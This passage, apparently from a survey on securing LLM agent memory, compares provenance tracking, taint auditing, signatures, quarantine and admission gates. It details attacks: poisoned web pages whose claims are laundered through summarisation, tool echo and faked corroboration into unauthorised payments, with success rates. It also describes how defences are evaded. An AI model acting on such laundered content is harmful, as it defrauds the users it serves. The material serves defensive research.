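However, labels tend to spread. Once a single untrusted email is in the context window, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the agent may soon be unable to act. Zhan and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving every memory the lowest label of any source in the conversation. Unauthorised and authorised actions both fell to 5.1%.

FIDES limits the spread by keeping untrusted results out of the main model's context. It stores them as variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading them. A second model with no access to tools can extract any detail the main model needs, in a fixed format. With the same policies in force, an agent using GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks with this design than with a simpler one, and an agent using OpenAI's o1 completed 16% more.

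CaMeL, another system from 2025, also hides untrusted data from the model that plans the task. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that arrive during the task. This makes it hard to handle a request such as "do the jobs on this list", where the agent must read the list before it can plan.

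The user must approve any action that the labels don't permit, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many of these requests may stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce the number of requests with Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that takes the policies into account when it plans. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, such as an email containing ten jobs, once instead of approving each action separately. On AgentDojo, it reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.9.

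The saving carries a risk, because one endorsement covers everything in the email, including any instruction the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests on harmless tasks and assumed the user would approve them, so their figures don't show how people would respond to an email with a hidden attack.

### A firewall for memory

FIDES and CaMeL protect an agent while it works on a task. Protecting memory also requires the labels to survive consolidation and still apply when the agent acts weeks later. For this purpose, Xu and colleagues built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), a software layer between the agent, its memory and its tools.

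PPMF stores each memory with its source, trust level, rewrite history, risk labels and a flag for content derived from outside. The model writes only the text of the memory, and the platform fills in the other fields from its own records. If a web page contains the words "the user has confirmed this", they may end up in the text but do not affect the trust level.

The platform also sorts every tool call into one of five risk classes: reading, navigation, external effects (such as sending an email or deleting a file), purchases and changes to credentials. The class determines the trust level the call needs.

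| Trust level, from lowest to highest | Typical origin | Actions it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No recorded source | None |
| External | Web page or incoming email | Reading |
| Trusted tool | Authenticated tool with trusted inputs | Reading |
| User history | Earlier message from the user | Reading and navigation |
| User-confirmed | Recorded confirmation by the user | All five classes |
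| System | The platform itself | All five classes |

A single ranking of authority is a simplification. Zhan and colleagues avoid one because authority depends on how the text is used, as in their calendar example. PPMF partly accounts for this by tying each endorsement to a particular user, target, risk class and scope.

Before a tool call runs, PPMF identifies which memories support its arguments. If the call cites memories by identifier, PPMF uses those. Otherwise, it converts account numbers, web addresses and file names to a standard form and looks for them in the memories' metadata. If several memories match, PPMF applies the lowest trust level among them. If the match is partial or missing, it treats every retrieved memory as support and again applies the lowest level. Without this step, a confirmed memory about one supplier could help authorize a payment to another.

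In the running example, payment A is in the purchase class and its account number derives from W, so PPMF would block the payment until a user confirmed that account for that purpose.

### Testing the firewall

Every test case has two tasks. In Task A, the agent reads outside content and consolidates it into memory. In Task B, it retrieves the memory and may take a high-risk action. An attack counts as successful only if the memory leads to an action the user neither requested nor confirmed. The researchers measured laundering separately, as the share of cases in which the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

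Xu and colleagues had six models write memories for 96 attack cases based on AgentDojo:

| Model that wrote the memories | Laundering rate | Attack success without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 5.2% |

Most attacks failed with five of the six models, yet nearly all of the memories no longer identified their source. A developer who measured only successful attacks would have missed the problem. On a smaller set of 30 attacks that the researchers wrote themselves, memories from Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action in 93.3% of cases.

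Xu and colleagues' laundering rates are much higher than the 17.8% average that Zhan and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues used small, older models and a prompt that asked for helpful memories, with no tracking of sources, while Zhan and colleagues counted every claim that a model left out as a non-failure. The higher figures therefore describe a badly configured system better than a typical one.

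Filters that looked for suspicious wording did poorly. One that searched for phrases typical of prompt injection stopped no attacks based on the Qwen2.5-14B memories, because consolidation had already removed those phrases. Another, which blocked mentions of payments, credentials and the like, reduced attack success on the 30 cases from 93.3% to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. This second filter had no effect on another set of 30 attacks with more indirect wording. Both filters used simple pattern matching, so their failure is weak evidence about the best current classifiers, though Fei and colleagues' theorem also limits those.

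With PPMF, no unauthorised high-risk action got through in the main tests. These included 629 attacks from recorded AgentDojo runs and 3,680 web pages adapted from a browser-agent benchmark, about half of them malicious. PPMF also allowed all confirmed actions in these tests, except when the agent retrieved irrelevant memories instead of the one that recorded the confirmation. With 20 irrelevant memories in the store, PPMF allowed 79.4% of confirmed actions when the agent retrieved ten memories and 99% when it retrieved twenty.

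The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. A filter that looked for signs of origin after ordinary consolidation stopped no attacks, because consolidation had removed those signs. Memories that named their source in the text, with no check before the action, were no safer than ordinary ones and sometimes less safe. A check without reliable metadata stopped every attack, but in most tests it also stopped every legitimate action. A simple filter on memories with intact provenance did as well as the full system in all four comparisons. The tests therefore show the value of keeping the metadata and acting on it, but they do not show that PPMF's detailed risk classes improve on a simpler check.

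Some metadata errors made PPMF block confirmed actions, while others let attacks through. When 20% of the provenance fields were missing, PPMF still stopped every attack but allowed only 81.4% of confirmed actions. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they labelled 10% of risky actions as read-only, 11.2% did. Relabelling 10% of outside sources as user history let no attacks through, because high-risk actions need confirmation whatever their source.

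PPMF's zero depends on the platform recording each source correctly, assigning the right risk class, protecting its confirmation records from forgery and matching each argument to the right memories. PPMF checks for a confirmation, which the legitimate actions in the tests had and the attacks lacked. The result confirms that the software applies its rule, but it doesn't show how often a real platform would get the labels right. It also doesn't cover a series of low-risk actions that add up to harm, or a memory that several customers share.

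### Authority bound to origin

Under PPMF, an outside claim can justify a payment only after a user has confirmed it. Louck's design, called TMA-NM, offers a second route. It starts from three ways in which an attacker can make an untrusted claim look trustworthy:

- **Self-summarisation:** the agent rewrites W in its own words, and the result looks like the agent's own note.
- **Trusted-tool echo:** a trusted accounting tool receives the number from W and returns it in its output.
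- **Manufactured corroboration:** the attacker puts the same number on several web pages, so that it appears to have independent support.

When the agent saves an item, TMA-NM fixes the item's authority based on the channel it came through. Items derived from untrusted content stay untrusted however the agent rewrites them. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted. Several untrusted pages together have no more authority than one.

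An untrusted claim can still lead to action if at least two independent, trusted sources support it, such as the company's supplier register and a confirmation service at the bank. It can also lead to action if the user gives a single-use authorisation for one specific action, including the account and the amount. If the account number changes after the user has agreed, the authorisation no longer applies. When Louck removed the route through independent sources, task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

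Requiring two sources offers little protection if both copy their data from the same place. In a test on three models, two compromised sources with a shared origin triggered the attacker's action in 67% of cases when the software only counted sources, and in none when it recognised the shared origin. Two unrelated compromised sources also succeeded in 67% of cases, until Louck raised the requirement to three. No one yet knows how often two independent sources exist for an ordinary business decision. When they don't, the agent has to ask the user.

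Louck checked the design in TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes state, using a program that examines every state the system can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two independent sources. A defence based on content, or on links that an attacker can break, failed when the agent saved an untrusted item, paraphrased it and acted on it. The model was also unsafe without a record of origin made at the time of writing. The full design was safe in all 3,270 reachable states.

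The program also confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, and Louck argues by hand that this holds for a memory of any size. The model permits an action only when the security condition holds, so the proof mainly confirms that rewriting can't get around that condition, provided the labels are correct.

Tests with eight models gave similar results. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones succeeded. With TMA-NM, none of 192 attempts succeeded for the direct attack or for any of the three kinds of laundering, and the agent carried out the same supported legitimate actions as before. A defence in the style of MemLineage, which relies on recorded links between items, let through 47% of laundered attacks. Louck also reports that systems like FIDES and CaMeL fail completely, but the test used a simple substitute for them that assumed all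 stored memories were clean. The result shows that this assumption is dangerous, but it doesn't show that either system would fail if it labelled memory as untrusted.

TMA-NM has to know which stored value the agent used when it acted, and one of Louck's studies inferred this by matching text. An attacker could defeat such matching by disguising the value or by splitting an account number into fragments that the model puts together in its reasoning.

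### When the user confirms a false claim

Suppose the fraudster behind W also writes to the finance department in the supplier's name and gives the same account number. Finance sees that the two numbers match and confirms the account. The confirmation is genuine and the software has applied its rules correctly, but the money goes to the fraudster. Xu and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their guarantee, and Louck's single-use authorisation only ensures that the payment matches what the user approved.

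A narrow approval can at least limit the loss. If finance approves one payment of a stated amount, the approval doesn't cover next month's payment or a larger sum. The approval request can also show that the payment details came from a web page, which gives finance a reason to call the supplier on a phone number it already has.

An agent can catch the error by checking an independent source. When Kwon gave the access-control agent a staff directory to check against the false memory about Alice, all three models tested made the right decision every time without passing any requests to a human. However, the directory was correct by design, and the result might not hold if an attacker had altered it too.

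## Recording where a memory came from

PPMF and TMA-NM both check a memory's recorded origin before letting it justify an action, so they can fail if that record is wrong or missing. Database researchers studied such records long before agents had memories. A database query combines rows from several tables, and someone who finds an error in the result needs to know which rows to correct.

### Why, where and how

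Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance lists each set of source records that is enough to produce a result. Where-provenance gives the place a particular value came from. In the running example, the why-provenance of summary S is the single set {W, U}, because the agent needed both web page W and the user's message U to write it. The where-provenance of the account number in S is a line on W, and no part of the number came from U.

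Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) added how-provenance, which also records how the sources combine. It represents each source as a variable, multiplying variables when the result needs both sources and adding them when either is enough. The resulting expressions form a semiring, a system that follows most of the usual rules of addition and multiplication but need not allow subtraction or division.

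If S needs both sources, its provenance is W·U. Deleting W is represented by setting W to 0 and U to 1, which gives 0·1 = 0, so S loses its support. If either source is enough, the provenance is W + U, and deleting W gives 0 + 1 = 1, so U still supports S.

Real cases mix the two. Suppose the company's supplier register, R, lists the same account number as W. The number then has provenance W + R. Procedure P needs both the number and the payment rule from U, so its provenance is

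(W + R)·U = W·U + R·U.

Deleting W leaves R·U, which still supports P, but deleting U removes all of P's support. A plain list of P's parents (W, R and U) doesn't show this difference.

The same expression can also be used to compute a trust level, by replacing multiplication with taking the lower of two levels and addition with taking the higher. If W is external and R is user-confirmed, the number counts as user-confirmed. The non-amplification rule would have kept it at W's level. Ten more web pages with the same number would not raise its level, because the highest of ten external levels is still external. The calculation depends on R being a separate source from W. If a clerk copied the number into the register from W, then R's provenance is W, and deleting W removes the support from both.

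### Why a language model breaks the database case

A database can compute these expressions because the query specifies exactly which rows it combines and how. A language model has no such query, so any text in the context window, or anything the model learned in training, may affect any word of the output. Nobody can tell from the output which text did.

Even more detailed logs cannot show whether W affected S. As Wang and colleagues point out, software can record that W was in the context window when the agent wrote S, but not what the agent would have written without W, because that run never happened. The model's own account is also weak evidence, since the model may cite a passage it did not use or fail to mention a memory it acted on.

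Some edges in an agent's derivation graph are therefore estimates, which can be wrong. A false edge links a memory to a source that played no part in it, so the agent may refuse a legitimate action or an operator may delete a good record. If an edge is missing, a contaminated descendant stays in use after someone has corrected its source.

| Way of drawing edges | Likely false edges | Likely missing edges | Cost |
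|---|---|---|---|
| Link everything in the context window | Every unrelated text in the window | Few, if the software logs the whole window | Almost none |
| Ask a model which inputs mattered | Texts on the same subject that the writer did not use | Heavily reworded sources, or sources that manipulate the model | One extra model call per write |
| Remove an input and run the model again | Inputs whose removal coincides with a chance change in the output | Inputs that duplicate one another | One extra run per input |

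If the canteen menu is in the context window when the agent writes S, the first method makes the menu a parent of S. One such edge does little harm, but the harm accumulates as edges are added. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) scripted 13 cases in which the agent had both trusted and untrusted material in its context and the user wanted a legitimate action. A rule that treated the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13 actions. Tracing each argument of the tool call separately allowed nine of them to go ahead, in some cases by replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted source.

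The third method comes closest to showing what influenced the output, but it can miss inputs that duplicate each other. If the account number has provenance W + R, removing either W or R alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the number, so testing inputs one at a time would find neither edge. Testing every combination of ten retrieved records would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs, and each combination might need several runs because model outputs vary.

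### NeuroTaint: matching text, then removing it

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in NeuroTaint, a program that audits an agent's log after a run. A taint label marks data as coming from an untrusted source. NeuroTaint saves the label with each stored memory and restores it when the agent retrieves that memory, even days later in another session.

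When the agent makes a sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint looks for traces of each untrusted source in the call's arguments. It first searches for a random marker it had appended to the source, then looks for shared wording, and then compares embeddings to catch paraphrases. It also compares the arguments with short chunks of the source, because a single planted sentence barely affects the embedding of a long page.

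If NeuroTaint finds no match, the source may still have affected which tool the agent chose. To check, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant. Its published prompt has a second model predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. This takes less computation than rerunning the agent, but it depends on the second model's judgement.

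The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content was meant to influence the sensitive call.

| System | False alarms (of 200) | Missed cases (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 16 | 13 |
| FIDES | 106 | 92 |

Microsoft's FIDES treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence, so it raised many false alarms. It also missed 92 cases, but 40 of them came from four frameworks in which it never raised any alarm, so those misses look more like a problem with the test setup than a weakness of path-based tracking.

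Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that no longer resembled the source, mostly because it had been paraphrased repeatedly. It missed three of the ten Mem0 cases, its worst result on any framework. Its false alarms mostly occurred when the output shared a subject with the source or when the model could have produced the content without it.

The researchers labelled each scenario by the influence they had designed into it, without checking what influenced the model in each run. The error counts therefore measure how well NeuroTaint recovers the intended flow of information. Better labels would be hard to produce because, as Wang and colleagues note, one run can have several defensible dependency graphs. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a parent.

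The audit added about 0.25 seconds per execution unit, which is short enough for routine use. But because it runs afterwards, it can report a bad payment but can't prevent it.

### Links back to the original text

Another approach makes the edges easier to draw by limiting what the model sees when it writes a summary. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this with TierMem, which keeps memory in two tiers. The lower tier holds the full conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which nobody can edit once they are complete. When a page fills up, the system writes short summaries for the upper tier and automatically links them to that page.

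The links are coarse, so if a page contains both the text of W and the user's message U, the link can't show which of them supplied the account number. But someone who doubts a summary only has to read about a page instead of months of conversation.

TierMem uses the links to answer questions. It retrieves summaries first, and a small model decides whether they contain enough detail. If they don't, the system reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches further. It can then save what it found as a new summary with links to the pages it used.

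The researchers tested it on 1,540 questions about long conversations from LoCoMo:

| Version of TierMem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Summaries, with a keyword search of the pages when needed | 83.6% |
| Summaries, with linked pages when needed | 85.1% |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% |

The links themselves added 1.5 percentage points, or about 23 questions. This small gain was concentrated, as one would expect, in the questions that the system referred to the original pages, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.7%.

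The case for keeping the originals is stronger. In four other systems that answer from summaries or extracted facts, 14.7–23.3% of all questions failed because the stored memories lacked necessary evidence that was in the original conversation. A provenance link can't recover a missing detail if the system has deleted the text it points to.

Zhu and colleagues call the saved findings "verified", meaning only that the original pages support them. If the fraudster's web page is in the log, TierMem can verify the wrong account number against it. The researchers tested for lost detail but did not test for hostile content.

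### MemLineage, step by step

MemLineage, the system that Ouyang and Hou built, adds protection against tampering and carries distrust from a source to its descendants.

MemLineage first signs each memory. Every permitted writer, such as the user or the agent, has a private key, which MemLineage uses to compute a signature from the memory's content and metadata. The metadata includes the writer, the time, the trust level, the memory's parents, and hashes of the source data and context. A hash is a short value that almost certainly changes if anything in the original changes. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and altering the text or its trust level makes the check fail.

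MemLineage then enters a hash of the memory's identifier and signature in a Merkle log. The log repeatedly combines hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. Changing an old entry would change the root. Proving that an entry is in a log of 1,024 entries requires only about ten other hashes. If an operator deletes a memory, the log keeps the original entry's hash and adds a marker recording the deletion.

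In the derivation graph, each edge from a parent p to a new memory c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. There are three ways to set the weight: give every text in the recorded context a weight of 1, ask a second model for a score, or measure the writing model's attention to each parent. The researchers did not test the attention method, and commercial providers usually don't expose attention values, which are internal to the model.

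The trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new memory takes its level from its parents by the rule

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p),

where τ is a threshold and the bracketed term equals 1 if the weight exceeds it and 0 otherwise. This is the non-amplification rule with the numbering reversed, except that it ignores weak edges.

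Suppose W has level 3 and U has level 0, their edges to S have weights 0.9 and 0.8, and the threshold τ is 0.3. Both edges count, so S gets level max(3, 0) = 3. If a judge model had scored W's influence at only 0.2, W's edge would not count and S would get level 0, even though its text would still contain the account number. If no parent passes the threshold, the memory also counts as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou prove by induction that distrust persists along any chain whose edge weights all exceed τ. If a parent has level 2 or 3 and the weight of its edge to a child exceeds τ, the maximum for the child is at least 2, and the same reasoning applies to the child's own children. The proof does not show that the weights are right.

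A judge's confidence may also fall as a claim moves further from its source. In one scripted schedule, the weight is 0.90 at the first rewriting and falls by 30% at each later one, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the label lasts through four rewritings and is lost at the fifth. A higher threshold would remove the label sooner, so an operator who expects long chains of rewriting needs a low one.

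When the agent retrieves a memory, MemLineage checks its signature and its place in the log, then attaches its trust level. A separate rule then determines whether the memory may justify a sensitive action.

### What a scripted test can show

The main tests used three attacks:

- **Unregistered writer:** the attacker plants a memory signed with a key that the system doesn't recognise.
- **Legitimate route:** the attacker gets text into memory through a permitted channel, so it carries the agent's own valid signature.
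- **Derivation:** the attacker plants text in an outside source, the agent summarises it, and the summary triggers a sensitive action in a later session.

| Defence | Unregistered writer | Legitimate route | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Full MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

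These tests didn't use a language model. The attacks followed a fixed script, and MemLineage gave the link to every recorded parent a weight of 1. Ouyang and Hou repeated the tests 1,000 times with identical results, which confirms that the program is deterministic. The tests isolate one component and show that signatures alone don't stop laundering. But they can't show how often the attack would succeed against a live model, whether a judge model would assign sensible weights, or what an attacker would try after a first failure.

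The live tests were small. In one run with GPT-5.3-Codex, every attack failed even without a defence, so the run didn't show whether MemLineage works. In another test, the same model summarised an outside document and used the summary in a later session. It took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

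Ouyang and Hou also scripted attacks to evade their own system. An attack succeeded if the software failed to record the untrusted parent, if the parent's weight fell below the threshold, or if the chain grew long enough for the weights to fade. Stricter settings blocked all three, partly by refusing sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents. But they also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which a user had directly saved a reminder to send an email.

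Missing parents could be common. MemLineage's automatic linking uses the agent's most recent retrieval as the list of possible parents. If the agent retrieves W, then something else, and then writes S, W is no longer on the list, although it may still be in the context window. In Louck's tests, laundered attacks often got past a similar defence, which also suggests that recorded links are a weak point.

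### Who writes the record, and what a log proves

As in PPMF, the platform should write the provenance fields, because only the platform can detect which channel a text came through. It should write them when it saves the memory, since the original context may be gone later.

Every piece of software that brings data in therefore has to label it correctly. When Ouyang and Hou tested payments on AgentDojo, they used the benchmark's answer key to mark which bill details MemLineage should trust. At a company, the accounting connector would have to mark genuine bills, and nothing else, as trusted.

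A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show whether the original entry was true. If the agent copies a fraudulent account number from W into S and signs S, the signature is valid and the log entry is intact. An auditor can establish that the agent saved exactly this text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. The auditor also can't use the log to find a memory or a parent that the software never recorded.

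Even proof that memories haven't been altered depends on who holds the log. MemLineage keeps the log's root on the machine that runs the agent, so someone who controlled that machine could rewrite the memories, sign them again and build a new log with a new root. An outside auditor would notice only if they had kept a copy of the old root. Ouyang and Hou exclude attackers with this control, but a company investigating its own staff can't rule them out.

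### What existing memory systems record

Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems on five functions. In the table, "full" means an explicit, documented mechanism, "partial" means a mechanism that is indirect or covers only some memories, and "data only" means the system exposes relevant information but doesn't act on it.

| System and what it stores | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicts | Out-of-date items | Checking against evidence |
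|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents (observations and reflections) | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| Reflexion (lessons from failures) | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| MemoryBank (past interactions) | Partial | Full | Data only | Data only | None |
| MemGPT (memory in several tiers) | Full | Full | Data only | Data only | None |
| LongMem (long-term model memory) | Partial | Full | None | Partial | None |
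| Mem0 (extracted facts) | Full | Full | Data only | Partial | Partial |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | Full | Full | Data only | Partial | None |

Mem0 has a full rating for writing even though its published algorithm stores no parents, so a full rating doesn't mean that a system keeps a complete derivation graph. None of the seven systems has a full rating for handling conflicts, spotting out-of-date items or checking a memory against its evidence. The researchers assigned the ratings without an independent second rater, so the gaps between neighbouring ratings matter less than the weak ratings on the right-hand side of the table.

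The survey puts FIDES and NeuroTaint in a single row and gives them full ratings for conflicts and checking. Both observe memory from outside instead of storing it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the records from such systems don't last beyond the session. That fits FIDES, but NeuroTaint saves its graph at the end of each session and reloads it at the start of the next. The survey's descriptions of general-purpose logging and provenance tools mention no signatures or other protection against later changes, so anyone relying on these tools' records has to trust whoever keeps them.

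## Holding unverified content in quarantine

Provenance records can show that the account number in summary S came from web page W, but an operator still has to decide what the agent may do with the number until someone checks it. Quarantine keeps the item in the store but prevents the agent from retrieving it or acting on it. A reviewer can read the item, compare it with later evidence, and release or revoke it. The agent may be told that an account number is awaiting review, as long as it can't see the number.

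Several other measures resemble quarantine:

| Measure | Does the store keep the item? | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No, the software rejects it before the write | No |
| Deletion | No | No, though its descendants may repeat it |
| Warning label | Yes | Yes, the model reads the item and the warning together |
| Low retrieval rank | Yes | Sometimes, depending on what else matches the query |
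| Quarantine | Yes | No, unless a reviewer releases it |

A filter that wrongly rejects a true memory loses it permanently. Gao and colleagues also point out that a defence acting when a record is written has access only to that record, its channel and the current memory. If three records look innocent but do harm together, the filter has to judge the first before the other two arrive. A quarantined record can be checked again when they arrive.

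Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested low ranking in Aegis, an open-source memory system from the author's own company. Aegis adds a weighted trust score to each memory's similarity score. A trusted memory stays above an untrusted one only while the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is below

w_t · Δτ / w_s,

where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity, and Δτ is the difference in trust, which was 0.7 in the test. With the default weights, the limit was 0.175. The planted memories imitated the wording of likely questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the ranking made no measurable difference. The agent answered 31.7% of 120 questions correctly, compared with 30% without the defence and 85% before the attack.

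A higher trust weight raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi planted nothing and labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted, the same setting kept all of that evidence out of the results, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. A low rank can therefore exclude a memory completely even if nobody decided to exclude it. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of untrusted results, but has not built a system that does this.

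### Before first use and after an incident

Quarantine at write time holds an item before the agent has used it. Nothing has been derived from the item yet, so holding it by mistake only delays its use. If the agent's software holds W on arrival, the account number never gets into S, procedure P or cached answer C.

By the time an operator quarantines an item after an incident, the agent may have relied on it for weeks. Holding W leaves the number in S, P and C, so the operator has to hold those as well. Payment A has already gone out. The operator should quarantine an item on suspicion alone, because every further retrieval can create more descendants.

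Dash and colleagues also recommend checking each item after it is written to memory and before it is first used. Their proposed monitor compares the item with what the agent is authorised to store, which actions it may take and which outside addresses it may contact.

### What should release an item

A reviewer should release an item only on evidence that is relevant to the claim and independent of the item. Finance could check the account number, for example, by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had. The release is an endorsement, so the reviewer should record who approved the account number, on what evidence and for what purpose. The release should cover only the account number, not the rest of W.

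Time in storage is not evidence that an item can be trusted, and neither is passing a filter for hostile wording. If nobody reviews the item, the system should therefore keep it in quarantine or delete it, but never release it automatically.

A second memory with the same content may also add nothing. Let H be the claim that the number is correct, and let E₁ and E₂ be two memories that state it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of H after both are

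P(H)/P(¬H) × P(E₁|H)/P(E₁|¬H) × P(E₂|E₁,H)/P(E₂|E₁,¬H).

Suppose E₁ is W and E₂ is S. The agent would have copied the number from W into S whether it was right or wrong, so the last factor is 1. If the odds start even and W is four times as likely to show this number when the number is correct as when it is wrong, W raises the probability that it is correct to 80%. Adding S leaves the probability at 80%, whereas an independent source as good as W would raise it to about 94%.

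Reviewers should count a claim's independent origins, not the memories that repeat it. The derivation graph helps identify copies inside the store, but it can't show that two websites took a figure from the same forged letter.

Repetition can also skew automated votes. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested an agent that answers each question five times, using a different random sample of the retrieved memories each time, then takes a vote. In a test with 15 company-policy questions and one false memory planted for each, the false answer won 93.3% of the votes when the software counted identical wordings. Answers based on the false memory repeated the same claim, while the other answers varied in wording and split the vote. When the same model labeled each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software counted the labels, the false answer won 13.3% of the votes in a single run and 37.8%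 over 450 trials.

### Screening by content

Aegis also screens new memories in four stages. In Karunanidhi's tests, the screen caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections but refused none of 360 plainly worded false statements. Those statements made up 1.2% of the store and caused the fall in accuracy from 85% to 30%. The screen also wrongly refused 109 of 124,462 ordinary conversation rounds (0.09%) because they appeared to contain passwords or other credentials.

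ConsistencyGate, which Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, developed, compares a proposed memory with supporting text. It asks a model K times how strongly context c supports fact m, on a scale from 0 to 1, and admits the fact if the average score reaches a threshold τ:

(s₁ + … + s_K)/K ≥ τ.

The recommended settings are K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Zhang and Li tested the gate on real conversations and added equal numbers of correct and false facts to them. They had already stored the correct facts, so the gate had evidence to compare with each new claim. With Qwen2.5-32B, the share of admitted facts that were false fell from 50% to 34.1% on one set of conversations and 36.7% on another.

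On the first set, the gate rejected 42% of the correct facts and admitted 15 of the 50 false ones. On the second, it rejected only 7% of the correct facts but admitted 22 of the 41 false ones. It did worst on facts that the conversation only implied or spread over many turns. Llama-3.3-70B did better on the first set, with a false share of 19%, but it still rejected 32% of the correct facts. On short synthetic texts, the false share fell to 1.2% with Qwen2.5-32B.

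The gate checks whether a source supports a claim, not whether the source is right. It could catch a digit that an agent miscopied from W, but it would accept the fraudster's own number, because W fully supports it. If the gate instead compares new claims with existing memory, it has the problem that Chen and colleagues found, in which a consistency rule strengthens an error that is already in the majority.

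A-MAC, described by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026), admits memories based on whether they are worth keeping. Simple rules measure several features of a proposed memory, and a model judges how useful it will be. The type of content had the most influence on reliable admission. The design can reduce clutter, but a false account number looks as useful as the true one, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that the design doesn't address poisoning.

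### Trust scores and signed writes

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory store started empty and 6.67% when it started with six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient. With Llama-3.1-8B, success fell from 53% to zero. The agent was retrieving three memories at a time. When it retrieved ten, the two lower rates rose to 38% and 27%.

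The researchers tested 50 versions of the attack on only one pair of patients and one target question, so the result is stronger evidence that genuine memories can crowd out planted ones than it is for the exact rates. It also suggests that if strict quarantine holds back too many legitimate memories, the remaining store may be easier to poison.

Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that gives each proposed memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on factors such as code safety, relevance and whether the answer was correct. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, all 23 proposed memories scored 0.4 or lower, and the defence rejected every one, including harmless ones. In a run with Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 memories. All 82 scored 1.0, but 54 of them contained the attacker's instructions.

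In the Gemini run, no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned memories from the 28 harmless ones, because they all had the same score. In the GPT-4o-mini run, lowering the threshold would have admitted more memories, but nothing in the results suggests that it would have admitted the harmless ones first. In each run, a single model acted as both agent and judge, so the agent's mistaken confidence may have carried over into the scores.

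Signatures do not depend on the model's judgement. In Sharma's system, SMSR, a server attaches an authentication code to every memory written through the normal route, and the agent ignores memories without a valid code. Attackers who inserted memories directly into the database succeeded 93–100% of the time without this defence and never with it. Attackers who used the system as ordinary users succeeded 93–100% of the time even with the defence, because the server signed their memories too, as it would sign S.

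The voting procedure is meant for these authorised attackers. Suppose the agent retrieves m memories, of which t are false, and each of the five answers uses k of them. The probability that a sample contains no false memory is

p = C(m − t, k)/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k memories from m. If every sample with a false memory produces the false answer, the chance of a false majority is the chance that at least three of five samples contain one. With m = 20, k = 5 and t = 1, p is 0.75 and that chance is 10.4%. With three false memories, it is 68.4%. The observed rate with one false memory was 8%.

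The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with signatures alone, the same as without a defence, and 85% with voting added. The vote relies on a model that labels answers as correct or malicious. To label an answer about company policy, that model would often need to know the right answer already.

### MemTX: writing without committing

Databases distinguish between writing a change and committing it, which makes it final and visible to others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply this distinction to agent memory, so that an agent can record an observation without yet treating it as a belief. Each record has a value, a source with an authority weight, the writer's confidence, a validity period, access permissions and links to its parents. It is always in one of eight states:

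| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Raw | A new observation |
| Tentative | A draft that the agent has not committed |
| Validated | A draft that has passed validation |
| Committed | An accepted belief |
| Action-safe | A belief committed during a task that involves outside effects |
| Quarantined | A record that failed a check or lost its support, and that may be revalidated |
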